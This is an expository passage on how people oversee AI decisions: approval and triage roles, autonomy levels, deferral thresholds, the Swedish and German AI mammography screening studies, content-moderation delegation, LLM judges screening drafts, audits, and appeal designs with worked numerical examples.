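Approvers and triagers often appear together. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) explains how Claude Code decides when to ask its user. One set of rules blocks dangerous actions, another allows low-risk ones, and any action that neither set covers goes to the user. The software is the triager and the user is the approver. She sees only the actions sent to her, so her approval doesn't cover those the rules allowed. She can also choose a setting that removes these checks altogether, in which case she is no longer an approver.

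The same person may act as an AI agent's approver, auditor and backup at different times. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common arrangements: a person approves an action beforehand, inspects the result afterwards, or gets an alert only when the software detects a risk, such as sensitive data or low confidence. An organisation can choose a different arrangement for each tool the agent uses. For example, an office manager might approve every payment, check drafted letters on Fridays, and get alerts about calendar entries only when two of them clash.

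A person's role limits which mistakes they can catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that somebody who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in its details. For example, an office manager who approves "send the invoice to the client" can't see that the agent has the wrong address. Mitchell and colleagues note that the user of an agent also has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate and safe, and anticipating what it might lead to.

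### How much the user takes part

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by how far their designers let them work without the user. They define five levels and name each after the user's role:

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request and may suggest actions | Plans and controls the whole job |
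| Collaborator | Shares the planning and works on its own tasks alongside the user | Edits the plan and the agent's work, or takes over |
| Consultant | Plans and carries out the job, asking for expertise and preferences | Comments, requests changes or pauses the work, but may be unable to take over |
| Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or an action that needs consent | Approves, refuses, or supplies something missing, such as a password |
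| Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the activity log or shuts the agent down |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels by giving an agent the same model, tools and request at each one. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. When she is an operator, the agent suggests search terms as she does the research. When she is a collaborator, it might read and summarise reports while she analyses the data. When she is a consultant, it may ask what form she wants the final report to take, whereas when she is an approver, it has already chosen a bullet-pointed document and asks her to confirm.

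If the primary party is whoever controls the work, the user is primary when she acts as an operator. When she is a collaborator, the primary party varies from one part of the job to another. Once she becomes a consultant, the agent is primary, because it plans the work and makes the routine choices.

Feng and colleagues insist that autonomy is a design choice, separate from what the agent is capable of. Designers can require even a very capable agent to ask before every step. Yet their proposed test seems to measure the least help an agent needs to do a task well. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until the agent reaches a chosen level of accuracy. An agent could pass without help even though its designers made it ask for permission constantly, so I'd also want to record what it asks for in normal use.

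Other researchers have begun to use the scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts all five levels in its method for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for internal use, and recommends stricter governance as autonomy rises.

The scale covers only the user, whom Feng and colleagues define as whoever makes the initial request. The user can be another AI agent, so one agent may be another's approver. But the definition leaves out people the decision affects. If a lender's employee asks an agent to process an application, she is the user, and neither the applicant nor the appeals judge who hears his complaint has a role on the scale.

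### Matching the AI's role to the task

Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, start from the task and recommend a role for the AI. They rate the task's risk and complexity, each at three levels, and distinguish three roles:

- Autonomous AI does the work with little human involvement, which suits simple tasks with little at stake.
- Assistive or collaborative AI shares the work with a person, for example on tasks of moderate complexity and intermediate risk.
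- Adversarial AI argues against the person's judgement. Afroogh and colleagues recommend it for complex, high-risk decisions, in which a person leads and the AI looks for weaknesses in her reasoning.

In the terms used here, autonomous AI is the primary party and adversarial AI is a kind of adviser. People's preferences can override the ratings. For example, parents may want to read bedtime stories to their children themselves, no matter how well an AI could do it.

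The recommendations for the middle of the scale are hard to reconcile. Afroogh and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 study by Dai and Singh of how to use AI in healthcare. It favoured AI as a triager, or gatekeeper, for low-risk patients and as an adviser, giving a second opinion after a specialist, for high-risk patients. For some patients in between, where uncertainty was greatest, leaving the AI out gave better results. Afroogh and colleagues report this finding, but they also conclude that nothing justifies leaving people to work entirely without AI. The two claims conflict for those patients, and the finding is the better guide because it comes from an analysis of that particular problem, while the conclusion covers all tasks.

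### Pattern catalogues

Software designers collect "patterns", which are reusable solutions to recurring problems. Two catalogues from 2026 apply this idea to people who work with AI.

*Human-AI Collaboration* (Weiss, 2026) sorts patterns of collaboration by how independently the AI works and how often it takes the initiative. In Instruction, an expert knows how to do a task but has never put it into words, so she tries out prompts and refines them when the answers differ from her own judgement. In Delegation, she hands over a self-contained task that she understands well and reviews at least a sample of the results, because otherwise she may start accepting them without checking. In Assistance, the AI does the routine parts of a larger intellectual job, and in Co-creation it contributes a different perspective.

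All four patterns assume that a person is in control and knows the subject well enough to judge the AI's output, so they describe ways to work within an algorithm-in-the-loop system. Weiss notes that the patterns don't directly apply to novices, who couldn't tell when an answer was wrong.

*Human-AI Interaction Patterns* (Pautasso and Xu, 2026), the other catalogue, covers both kinds of system. According to Weiss, its ten patterns begin with a distinction between the "Centaur", in which the human drives the interaction, and the "Reverse Centaur", in which the AI does. This is close to the distinction between systems with a human primary party and those with an AI one. Most of the other patterns concern the flow of work, particularly whether the person and the AI handle an input in turn or at the same time. As with the loan officer, the order affects whether the person forms her own view.

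### Why put a person there?

A role is what somebody does in a system, and a purpose is the reason for having them do it. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why lawmakers might want a person involved in an algorithm's decisions. They call these "roles", but most of them are purposes in this sense:

1. Correction. The person fixes factual errors, adapts a decision to unusual circumstances or counteracts bias. For example, an algorithm may estimate a treatment's risk on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A physician who knows that her patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can adjust for that.
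2. Resilience. The person keeps the system working when the automation breaks down, or stops it in an emergency.
3. Justification. The person gives reasons, which help those affected to accept a decision or contest it.
4. Dignity. Some people hold that an important decision made by an algorithm alone treats its subject as an object, and that a human decision-maker shows respect.
5. Accountability. Somebody has to answer for the result. This can be fair if the person had the power, information and time to decide. A person without them may still take the blame, as what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge".
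6. Standing in. The person's presence shows that somebody has done something about the dangers of automation, whether or not it helps. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop serve this purpose.
7. Friction. People are slow, which is useful when speed is the danger. A regulator could require human approval of individual trades to slow down high-frequency trading.
8. Keeping a "warm body" in the job. The aim is to protect employment, so it hardly matters what the person contributes to the decision.
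9. Interface. The person helps others use the system, as a tax adviser does when she enters a client's details into specialised software and explains the result.

The list isn't exhaustive, and one person often serves several of these purposes. Only some of them involve improving decisions. A lawmaker may accept a less accurate system for the sake of dignity, for example, so accuracy alone can't show whether the person's involvement has succeeded.

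Adding a person to correct an algorithm's errors may not work. Crootof and colleagues describe a common mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that algorithms are bad at dealing with context and people are good at it, so they add a person and expect the strengths of both. They may get the weaknesses of both instead. For example, the person may slow the algorithm down, while the algorithm is too fast and rigid to leave her room to use her judgement. In Michigan, 44% of the fraud accusations that a person had reviewed were wrong. That is far below the 93% for accusations without human review, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. The state later agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud, but this alone does not address the errors that reviewers miss.

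Combining humans and automated systems can create new errors. In the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, giving people more control made the ship more dangerous because of how the controls worked. The new navigation system had been unreliable, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed several safeguards and let sailors at different stations transfer the steering to each other by accident. The notice of which station had control was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station was steering. The ship turned unexpectedly, seemed impossible to steer and hit another vessel, killing ten sailors.

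The reason for including a person also determines what power and understanding she needs. If she is there to correct errors, she must be able to change the result. If she is there to justify a decision, she must understand how the system reached it, but she needn't be able to change it. She needs neither if she is there only as a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame when the system fails.

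Crootof and colleagues give the example of an automated truck that must have an alert person at the wheel. Her role is backup, which could serve at least two purposes, correcting the truck's errors and preserving a trucking job. Correcting errors requires working controls, enough warning to use them and regular driving practice, whereas preserving the job only requires employing her. The two purposes can coexist for years, but they conflict if the truck becomes better than she is at handling emergencies. Her presence might then cause accidents, and the only reason to keep her would be to preserve the job. Crootof and colleagues warn that professions tend to defend their jobs with arguments about correcting errors. That makes it harder to consider other ways to reduce errors, such as requiring better software.

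## What does a triager do?

A nurse in an emergency department does three things that are all called triage. She ranks patients, so that someone with chest pain is seen before someone with a sprained wrist. She routes them, for example by sending a child to the paediatrician. And she closes some cases by telling a person with a mild cold to go home. Software can do all of this too. One example is Alibaba's routing of customer chats, which the section on backups covers.

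A triager who ranks or routes a case leaves the decision to somebody else, but one who closes a case decides it. A nurse who sends a patient home with a cold has decided against treatment, even if doctors officially make the treatment decisions. The lender's software likewise decides the cases of the 300 low scorers it refuses.

A triager that ranks cases in effect closes some of them when the queue is longer than the staff can work through. Suppose a city's health inspectors can visit 200 of its 1,000 restaurants each year, and they go in order of the risk predicted by software. The software then determines which 800 restaurants get no inspection that year, even if the city describes it as a tool for setting priorities.

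### The deferral rule

Software that decides some cases and passes on the rest needs a rule for telling them apart. The usual starting point is the "reject option", which the engineer C. K. Chow analysed for machines that read printed characters. This option lets a machine leave a character unidentified instead of guessing. Chow showed that it should do so whenever its chance of being right falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection.

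Let *p* be the AI's chance of being right about a case, *c* the loss from an error and *r* the loss from a refusal. If the AI decides, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss is *c* × (1 − *p*). The AI should refuse when that is more than *r*.

In a triage system, a refusal sends the case to a person, so *r* becomes the cost of her review. She makes mistakes too. If *h* is her error rate on cases like this one, her errors add an expected cost of *c* × *h*. The AI should therefore pass the case on when

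*c* × (1 − *p*) > *r* + *c* × *h*

Dividing by *c* and rearranging shows that the triager should pass the case on when the AI's chance of being right, *p*, is less than 1 − *h* − *r*/*c*.

Suppose an error costs 100 and a review costs 2. If the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, the threshold is 1 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.93. If she is wrong 15% of the time, it falls to 0.83. Here are the expected costs for three cases:

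| AI's chance of being right | Cost if the AI decides | Cost if a person with 5% errors decides | Cost if a person with 15% errors decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20 | 7 | 17 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 7 | 17 |

Both reviewers should get the case in the top row, and neither should get the one in the bottom row. The middle case should go only to the more accurate reviewer.

The AI should sometimes keep a case even when the person is more accurate. At *p* = 0.94, the AI is wrong 6% of the time and the better reviewer only 5%, but a review would lower the expected cost of errors by 1 and would itself cost 2, so the AI should keep the case. The rule also treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. A missed cancer is worse than a needless follow-up appointment, so a hospital would need separate values of *c* and *h* for each kind of error.

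### Learning to defer

The rule above uses a single error rate for the reviewer, but people find some cases much easier than others. Suppose the AI has a 0.90 chance of being right about each of two loan applications. One contains a letter explaining a gap in the applicant's income, and officers misjudge such files 2% of the time. The other depends on a pattern spread over hundreds of bank transactions, and officers misjudge those 30% of the time. With the same costs as before, the expected cost is 4 if an officer reviews the first file, 32 if an officer reviews the second, and 10 if the AI decides either one. The officer should therefore get only the first file, but a threshold based on the AI's confidence alone would treat both files the same.

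"Learning to defer" methods estimate this difference from data. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) describes them as routing whole cases to people, typically with a trained "rejector", a model that chooses who should decide. Some methods train the rejector together with the AI that makes the decisions, so the AI doesn't need to be good at cases that people will handle.

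The training data has to include past cases with a person's decision and, ideally, the right answer. The lender doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The estimates also depend on who made the past decisions, so if half the loan officers are replaced, the rejector still routes files based on how the previous staff performed.

### What breaks the rule

The rule needs the true value of *p*, but the software has only a score. A model is well calibrated if, among the cases it scores at 0.9, it is right about 90% of the time. Many models lose this property on data unlike their training data. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia and then applied it to Reddit. Of the Reddit comments that the model scored at 0.93 or more, only 58% were toxic. The first example had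 the same threshold of 0.93, so a system following the rule would let the AI act on all those comments, with a predicted error cost of at most 7 per comment. The actual cost would be 42, compared with 7 for a review by the better of the two people.

The reviewer's error rate is also easy to get wrong, because triage changes which cases she sees. A lender might measure an error rate of 5% on a normal mix of files and set the threshold at 0.93. Once the software keeps the easy files, she gets only hard ones, and her error rate might be 15%. Files with *p* between 0.83 and 0.93 then go to her when the AI should have kept them. Moving the threshold changes the mix again, so the lender has to measure her errors on the files she receives and do so again after each change.

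Because the rule judges each case separately, it may send 200 files a day to officers who can review only 100. The officers should then review the files that gain most from it. With the 5% reviewer, passing on a file with *p* = 0.60 saves 33, and passing on one with *p* = 0.90 saves 3. If there is only time for files that save more than 10, each review displaces another that would have saved about 10. Adding this lost saving to *r* gives *r* = 12, which lowers the threshold from 0.93 to 0.83. The right threshold therefore depends on how busy the staff are, and a fixed one will be wrong on some days.

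### Swedish breast screening: one reader or two

Breast screening is one of the few fields where researchers have tested AI triage on very large numbers of people. In many European programmes, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms, although the great majority show no cancer. If software could pick out the low-risk examinations, radiologists could spend less time on them.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial in Sweden tested this by randomly assigning 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the software closed no cases.

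*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If workload means the number of readings, about one in eight examinations got a second reader.

Detecting more cancers doesn't prove that triage is safe, because it doesn't reveal what the single readers missed. Interval cancers are better evidence. These are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the trial's results:

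| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared.

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so this isn't good evidence of a reduction. The trial was designed to rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and it narrowly did. It showed that replacing most second readings with software did not make screening much worse at catching these cancers.

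The higher sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity can rise without any fall in interval cancers. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers, so it goes up whenever screening finds more cancers, even if just as many appear later. The AI group had about 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't otherwise have come to light within two years. Some would presumably have been found at the next screening round, and finding those earlier may help. Others might never have caused harm. The expert panel is optimistic because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

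The trial also can't separate the effects of triage and detection support, since the AI group got both. The detection support may have led to the extra cancers being found, while the triage may have caused a few to be missed.

The low scores give some reason for concern. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes a retrospective study of the software used in MASAI. The version from the trial gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening but only 45.0% of the interval cancers. For a newer version, the figures were 93.5% and 44.5%. So more than half of the cancers that radiologists had missed would have gone to a single reader under MASAI's rule. Many may not have been visible at the time, in which case a second reader wouldn't have helped.

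### German breast screening: tags and alerts

The German PRAIM study used triage differently. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every examination. Software called Vara added two features for those who chose to use it:

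- It tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal in the radiologist's list of work. These made up 56.7% of the total.
- It provided a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read the examination without help. If she judged it unsuspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the region that concerned it, and she could keep or change her assessment.

This order keeps her first view independent, as the section on classifying systems recommended.

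Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the software marked 3,959 examinations for the safety net. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, because an alert appeared only if they had judged the examination unsuspicious. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues consider these cancers that screening would otherwise have missed. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up over two to three years will show how many of those women had cancer.

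Overall, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while recalls fell slightly, from 38.3 to 37.4 per 1,000. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that doesn't always become dangerous, so some of the gain may be overdiagnosis.

PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because it was not randomized. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it for the examinations tagged as normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, which put more of the likely cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically, and the small fall in recalls appears only after that correction. In the raw figures, radiologists recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. The study's author affiliations include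 Vara, which makes the software.

#### Would it be safe to close the normal cases?

Eisemann and colleagues also modelled what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. The reading workload would have fallen by 56.7%. Compared with screening without AI, detection would still have been 16.7% higher and recalls 15% lower. When radiologists read everything, detection was 17.6% higher.

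In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists still recalled 1,905 of these women, 20 of whom had cancer. Closing the tagged cases without review would have spared 1,885 women a recall that found no cancer, but it would have missed 20 cancers, or one for about every 7,700 tagged examinations. Leaving the recalls aside, reviewing these examinations is worthwhile under the deferral rule only if missing one cancer is worse than doing about 7,700 reviews. At an average of 39 seconds per tagged examination, that is about 84 hours of reading for each cancer found, or twice that with two readers. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this is a good use of a radiologist's time.

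The count of 20 may be too low because it includes only the cancers that radiologists found. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had tagged as normal, nearly twice the rate in the AI group. The tag may have made radiologists in the AI group less attentive. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, against 30 on those with neither a tag nor an alert. But they also recalled a slightly larger share of the tagged women than radiologists in the comparison group did, which doesn't fit that explanation. With so few cancers, the difference could be due to chance. Because radiologists chose their viewer, it could also be due to which examinations ended up in each group.

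The reading times also show that *r* isn't constant. Examinations in the safety net took a median of 99 seconds, about six times as long as the tagged ones. A department that closes its easy cases will therefore reduce its radiologists' reading time by a smaller percentage than their caseload.

### When people do the sorting

A person can also be the triager and decide which cases the AI may handle. Lai and colleagues proposed "conditional delegation", in which people mark the kinds of input on which they trust the AI before the system goes live. The AI then acts only on those, and the rest can go to manual review or to another model. Sorting cases one at a time would save little work because the triager would have to look at each of them.

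They tried this with content moderation. Reddit's moderators already write keyword rules for a tool called AutoModerator, which can report every comment containing a chosen word. Under conditional delegation, the system reports a comment only if it contains the word and the model also predicts that it is toxic. This makes it possible to use rules that would be useless by themselves, such as reporting every comment with the word "you". On Wikipedia, that rule was productive because the model could distinguish personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word well.

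Lai and colleagues recruited 240 online workers and randomly assigned them to write rules with or without the model's predictions. Half worked on Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, and half on Reddit comments, which didn't. The researchers judged the rules mainly by precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic.

On both sites, delegation rules had higher precision than the model alone, even though non-experts wrote them. They also beat plain keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, where the model was much weaker. Some participants also saw a list of the words the model most often based its predictions on. On Reddit, these participants' rules, taken together, had lower precision than plain keyword rules, possibly because the list led them to choose common words that appear in many harmless comments.

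Conditional delegation partly avoids the calibration problem. A person who searches for a word and reads the results can notice that the model does badly on those comments, even when its scores are high. But the Reddit results suggest that good rules can't make up for a model that is poor nearly everywhere. The experiment also followed moderators' current practice of taking no action on comments that match no rule, so the people who wrote the rules were closing cases too. Lai and colleagues didn't measure how many toxic comments the rules left in place.

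### Sending people to part of a case

So far, either a person or the AI has handled each whole case, but Tan and colleagues divide the case into aspects. Their AI assesses all of them, and a person assesses only the few where her judgement would add most. Orchestrators also divide work, but the aim here is to allocate limited human attention within one decision.

They derive a rule for choosing the aspects. In its simplest form, the value of asking a person about an aspect is the product of two quantities:

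- how much her judgement varies from case to case in ways that the AI's score doesn't predict
- how strongly that unpredicted part of her judgement affects the outcome, measured by the square of its coefficient in a linear model.

Under this rule, a large gap between AI and human scores does not always require a person's attention. If an AI scores every scientific paper's clarity exactly two points higher than people do, the system can subtract two points without anyone looking. But if it gives every paper an 8 for the quality of its evidence, while people's scores range from 2 to 9, its score is useless. A person should then check the evidence score, provided that evidence matters to the final verdict.

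Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They divided reviewing into ten aspects and tried to predict the average score that reviewers gave each paper. On its own, GPT-5-mini, asked directly for a verdict, would have accepted 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference rejected. But predictions that combined the AI's scores for all ten aspects with human judgements on three had an average error of about 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, the same as predictions that used human judgements on all ten and no AI.

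The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: whether the evidence supports the claims, originality, and significance. A conference could therefore have used a fixed list instead, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their rule did no better. The rule was useful for finding that list, which simpler methods failed to do. Assigning people the aspects on which person and AI were predicted to disagree most gave clearly worse predictions.

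These results are probably optimistic. Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgements from finished reviews, instead of having reviewers answer questions about three aspects, and then predicted scores that came from those same reviews. When they used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' scores, the benefit was somewhat smaller, though the rule still recovered most of it. They make no claim about time saved, since a reviewer has to read the paper however many questions she answers.

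The rule also never selected ethics. It relies on variation in the human scores, and the ethics scores hardly varied because only 1.6% to 3.8% of the reviews discussed the topic. Tan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance that people will always assess such matters. In their tests, including ethics added one question per paper and barely affected accuracy.

### Screening the AI's work before people see it

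Triage can also keep poor work from reaching reviewers. Suppose AI agents draft replies to customers and an employee must approve each one. If the agents write faster than she can read, the company might add another AI as a "judge" to send poor drafts back for revision before she sees them.

*When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) uses queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to work out when this helps. In one example, 30% of the AI's outputs are wrong, and the judge rejects 10% of the good outputs and passes 20% of the bad ones. Out of 100 outputs, it passes 63 good ones and 6 bad ones, and sends back 7 good ones and 24 bad ones. The reviewers then read 69 outputs instead of 100, and 91% of them are good instead of 70%. However, the AI has to redo the 7 good outputs that the judge rejected.

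Whether the price is worth paying depends on who is the bottleneck. In the example, the AI can produce 100 outputs an hour, the judge can check 90, and each human reviewer can read 10. (The hour is added here for illustration.)

| | 5 reviewers | 10 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Approved outputs per hour without the judge | 35 | 70 |
| Approved outputs per hour with as much screening as possible | 46 | 64 |

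Five reviewers can read only half of what the AI produces, so they get more done if the judge removes bad outputs first. Ten reviewers can read everything, so they don't need the judge to filter, and its false rejections make the AI waste time redoing good outputs.

Between these extremes, the best policy depends on the number of reviewers. With up to about six, the company should screen everything. With slightly more, the judge is at full capacity, and any work beyond that should go straight to people. Above about seven, the company should screen less and less, even though the judge has spare capacity, and with ten it should stop screening. A company that tested only the judge's accuracy would miss these changes, because the accuracy doesn't vary with the number of reviewers.

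By the same reasoning, the priority of different kinds of work can reverse depending on what is scarce. If reviewers are scarce, the judge should concentrate on the kind where its approvals are most reliable. If the AI's own capacity is scarce, the judge should concentrate on the kind where the smallest share of its rejections are mistaken.

Lin and Zhang support the model with proofs and simulations, not data from a real company. They also assume that human reviewers never make mistakes, so the model has no equivalent of *h*. This probably makes the judge look better than it is. A reviewer who finds that nine drafts in ten are good may read less carefully than one who finds an error in every third draft, and the six bad drafts that got past the judge are presumably the harder ones to spot.

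### Checking the cases nobody saw

The main objection to triage is that people rarely check the cases the software decides. An officer who makes a mistake on a file may hear about it from a colleague or the applicant, but when the software wrongly refuses a low-scoring applicant, the lender records the refusal as routine. Tan and colleagues add that an AI's errors are correlated across cases, unlike the scattered errors of individual people. If the software misreads the payslips of self-employed applicants, for example, it may refuse all of them, and reviewing the middling scores more carefully won't reveal the mistake.

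The usual reply is to audit at random. Tan and colleagues recommend giving a random fraction of cases a full human review, which would also supply fresh data for updating the triage rule, but they haven't tested this. Suppose the lender's officers review a random 30 of the 300 automatic refusals each month. If 10% of the refusals are wrong, the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one wrong refusal. If 1% are wrong, the chance is only about 26%, so the officers could take many months to notice.

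Random audits are almost useless for finding very rare errors. Radiologists in PRAIM found about one cancer in every 7,700 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. If a screening programme let AI close these cases, it would have to audit about 23,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding even one such cancer. But missed cancers tend to become apparent eventually, so the programme can check everyone it sent home by counting interval cancers, as MASAI did.

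The lender has no such second chance, because an applicant it wrongly refused goes elsewhere. An audit gives it only an officer's opinion that the applicant would have repaid. To find out, it could lend to a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays, accepting some losses.

In an audit, too, the officer should form her view before she learns the software's. The lender could mix the audited files into her normal queue without showing her the score, then compare her error rates on easy and hard files. It needs these rates anyway to set the threshold for deferral.

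## What does an appeals judge do?

A lender that can't audit every refusal can let applicants point out the mistakes. An applicant who thinks the software misread her payslips can take the refusal to an appeals judge. The judge might be an employee in the complaints office, an outside body or another piece of software.

Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, propose making appeals the main way people take part in automated decisions. Many current designs have a person check every output. Under "human-on-appeal", the AI decides every case, and a person reviews a decision only if somebody appeals it. They write mostly about medicine, where a patient, relative, doctor or insurer could appeal, but they also intend the design for lending and other fields.

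### Six reasons to wait for an appeal

Cohen and colleagues give six reasons for keeping people out until then:

1. It costs less. Experts see only contested cases, so a few of them can serve a system that makes a great many decisions.
2. Appeals bring in information. The patient may know something relevant that the model's designers left out, and that a person checking every output would also miss.
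3. Appeals give people a voice. Suppose software picks which embryo to implant in fertility treatment. A young patient who can afford another cycle may be content with its choice. An older patient with few eggs left may badly want an embryologist to look again, because accepting the software's verdict could mean never having a child.
4. People who take part from the start often make decisions worse, since they are less reliable than algorithms and may rely on biased information.
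5. A reviewer can weigh moral questions more carefully on appeal, so nobody has to try to "automate morality".
6. A reviewer can correct errors that come from facts too unusual for a model to include.

Psychologists call such facts "broken-leg cues", after an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema, but he has just broken his leg. He won't go, but broken legs are so rare that no sensible formula would include them.

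Cohen and colleagues give the medical example of a kidney patient in Hawaii. An algorithm may rightly consider the distance between donor and recipient, but Hawaii is so far from the mainland that a reviewer might decide the case differently. The example is slightly awkward because Hawaii's location is known in advance, so a programmer could write a rule for it. A patient who happens to be visiting her sister near the donor's hospital would be a clearer example. A fact that keeps turning up in appeals should be added to the model, which is the benefit described in the second reason.

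The fourth reason seems to count against the whole proposal, because if people are less reliable than the algorithm, it's odd to let them overrule it. Whether this objection holds depends on how many sound decisions the reviewer sees, as the worked example below shows.

### Rules borrowed from courts

Courts have long experience of designing appeals, and Cohen and colleagues take several design choices from the American federal system.

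The standard of review is how much weight the appeals judge gives to the first decision. Under "de novo" review she decides afresh, while under "clear error" review she reverses only an obvious mistake. Courts choose between them according to who is better placed to judge. For example, an appeals court defers to the trial judge on whether witnesses were believable, because the trial judge watched them testify. Cohen and colleagues would apply clear error review where the AI is probably better, such as in deciding whether a spot on an X-ray needs a closer look, and de novo review where the complaint is that the model itself is unfair.

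Centralised review sends similar appeals to the same people. American patent appeals go to one specialised court, whose judges tend to know more about science and patent law than other judges do. Hospitals that use the same AI could likewise send appeals to one expert body, perhaps an independent one like an auditing firm. That body would build up precedents that developers could follow. But the arrangement could fail because of patient privacy, hospitals' fear of liability, or how much each hospital has adapted the software to its own patients. As a compromise, Cohen and colleagues suggest a template for appeals handled within each hospital.

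Consolidation, or deciding many cases together, can expose a fault that no single case would reveal. Cohen and colleagues cite an algorithm that used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how much care they needed. Black patients' past care tended to cost less, so the algorithm recommended fewer resources for them than for equally sick white patients. The pattern might show up in a few hundred of these patients' files compared side by side, though any one file would look unremarkable.

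The last choice is how easy it should be to appeal. If everybody appeals, people end up reviewing everything again. To limit appeals, an organisation could let the reviewers choose which cases to hear, as the US Supreme Court mostly does, charge a fee, penalise frivolous appeals, or make the loser pay. If it worries that only well-resourced people will appeal, it could provide free "appeal assistants", modelled on public defenders, or even pay people who win.

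Cohen and colleagues admit that there was little direct evidence comparing such designs, and they mention only one test, in which users could appeal to an internal review board. Most of the relevant figures since then are counts of how often people appeal and win in working systems. They don't come from comparing two designs on the same cases, so human-on-appeal remains largely untested against the alternatives.

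### Why a reversal rate isn't an error rate

Suppose software refuses 10,000 loan applications, and 500 of the refusals are wrong. Appeals come from 10% of the people it wrongly refused and 2% of those it rightly refused. The reviewer reverses 80% of the wrong refusals that reach her and, by mistake, 5% of the right ones.

| | Wrong refusals | Right refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
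| Appeals | 50 | 190 | 240 |
| Reversals | 40 | 9.5 | 49.5 |

About 21% of appeals succeed (49.5 out of 240), though only 5% of the refusals were wrong. The reviewer corrects 40 of the 500 errors, leaving 460, and adds nine or ten new ones by approving people who should have been refused.

The reversal rate is the share of *appeals* that succeed, so it changes with who appeals, even if the software stays the same. Here are two variations, with the same reviewer:

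| | Reversal rate | Original errors left |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 21% | 460 |
| Half of the wrongly refused appeal | 48% | 300 |
| 1,000 refusals are wrong, but only 5% of those applicants appeal | 21% | 960 |

In the second row, the software is no worse and more of the people it wrongly refused get their loans, even though the reversal rate more than doubles. In the third row, the software makes twice as many errors, but the reversal rate stays the same.

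The number of reversals is more informative than the reversal rate. If the reviewer is usually right, dividing reversals by all decisions gives a rough minimum for the error rate. Here that is 49.5 out of 10,000, or about 0.5%, which is far below the true rate of 5% because 90% of wrongly refused applicants never appealed. To estimate the true rate, the lender needs the random audits described in the previous section.

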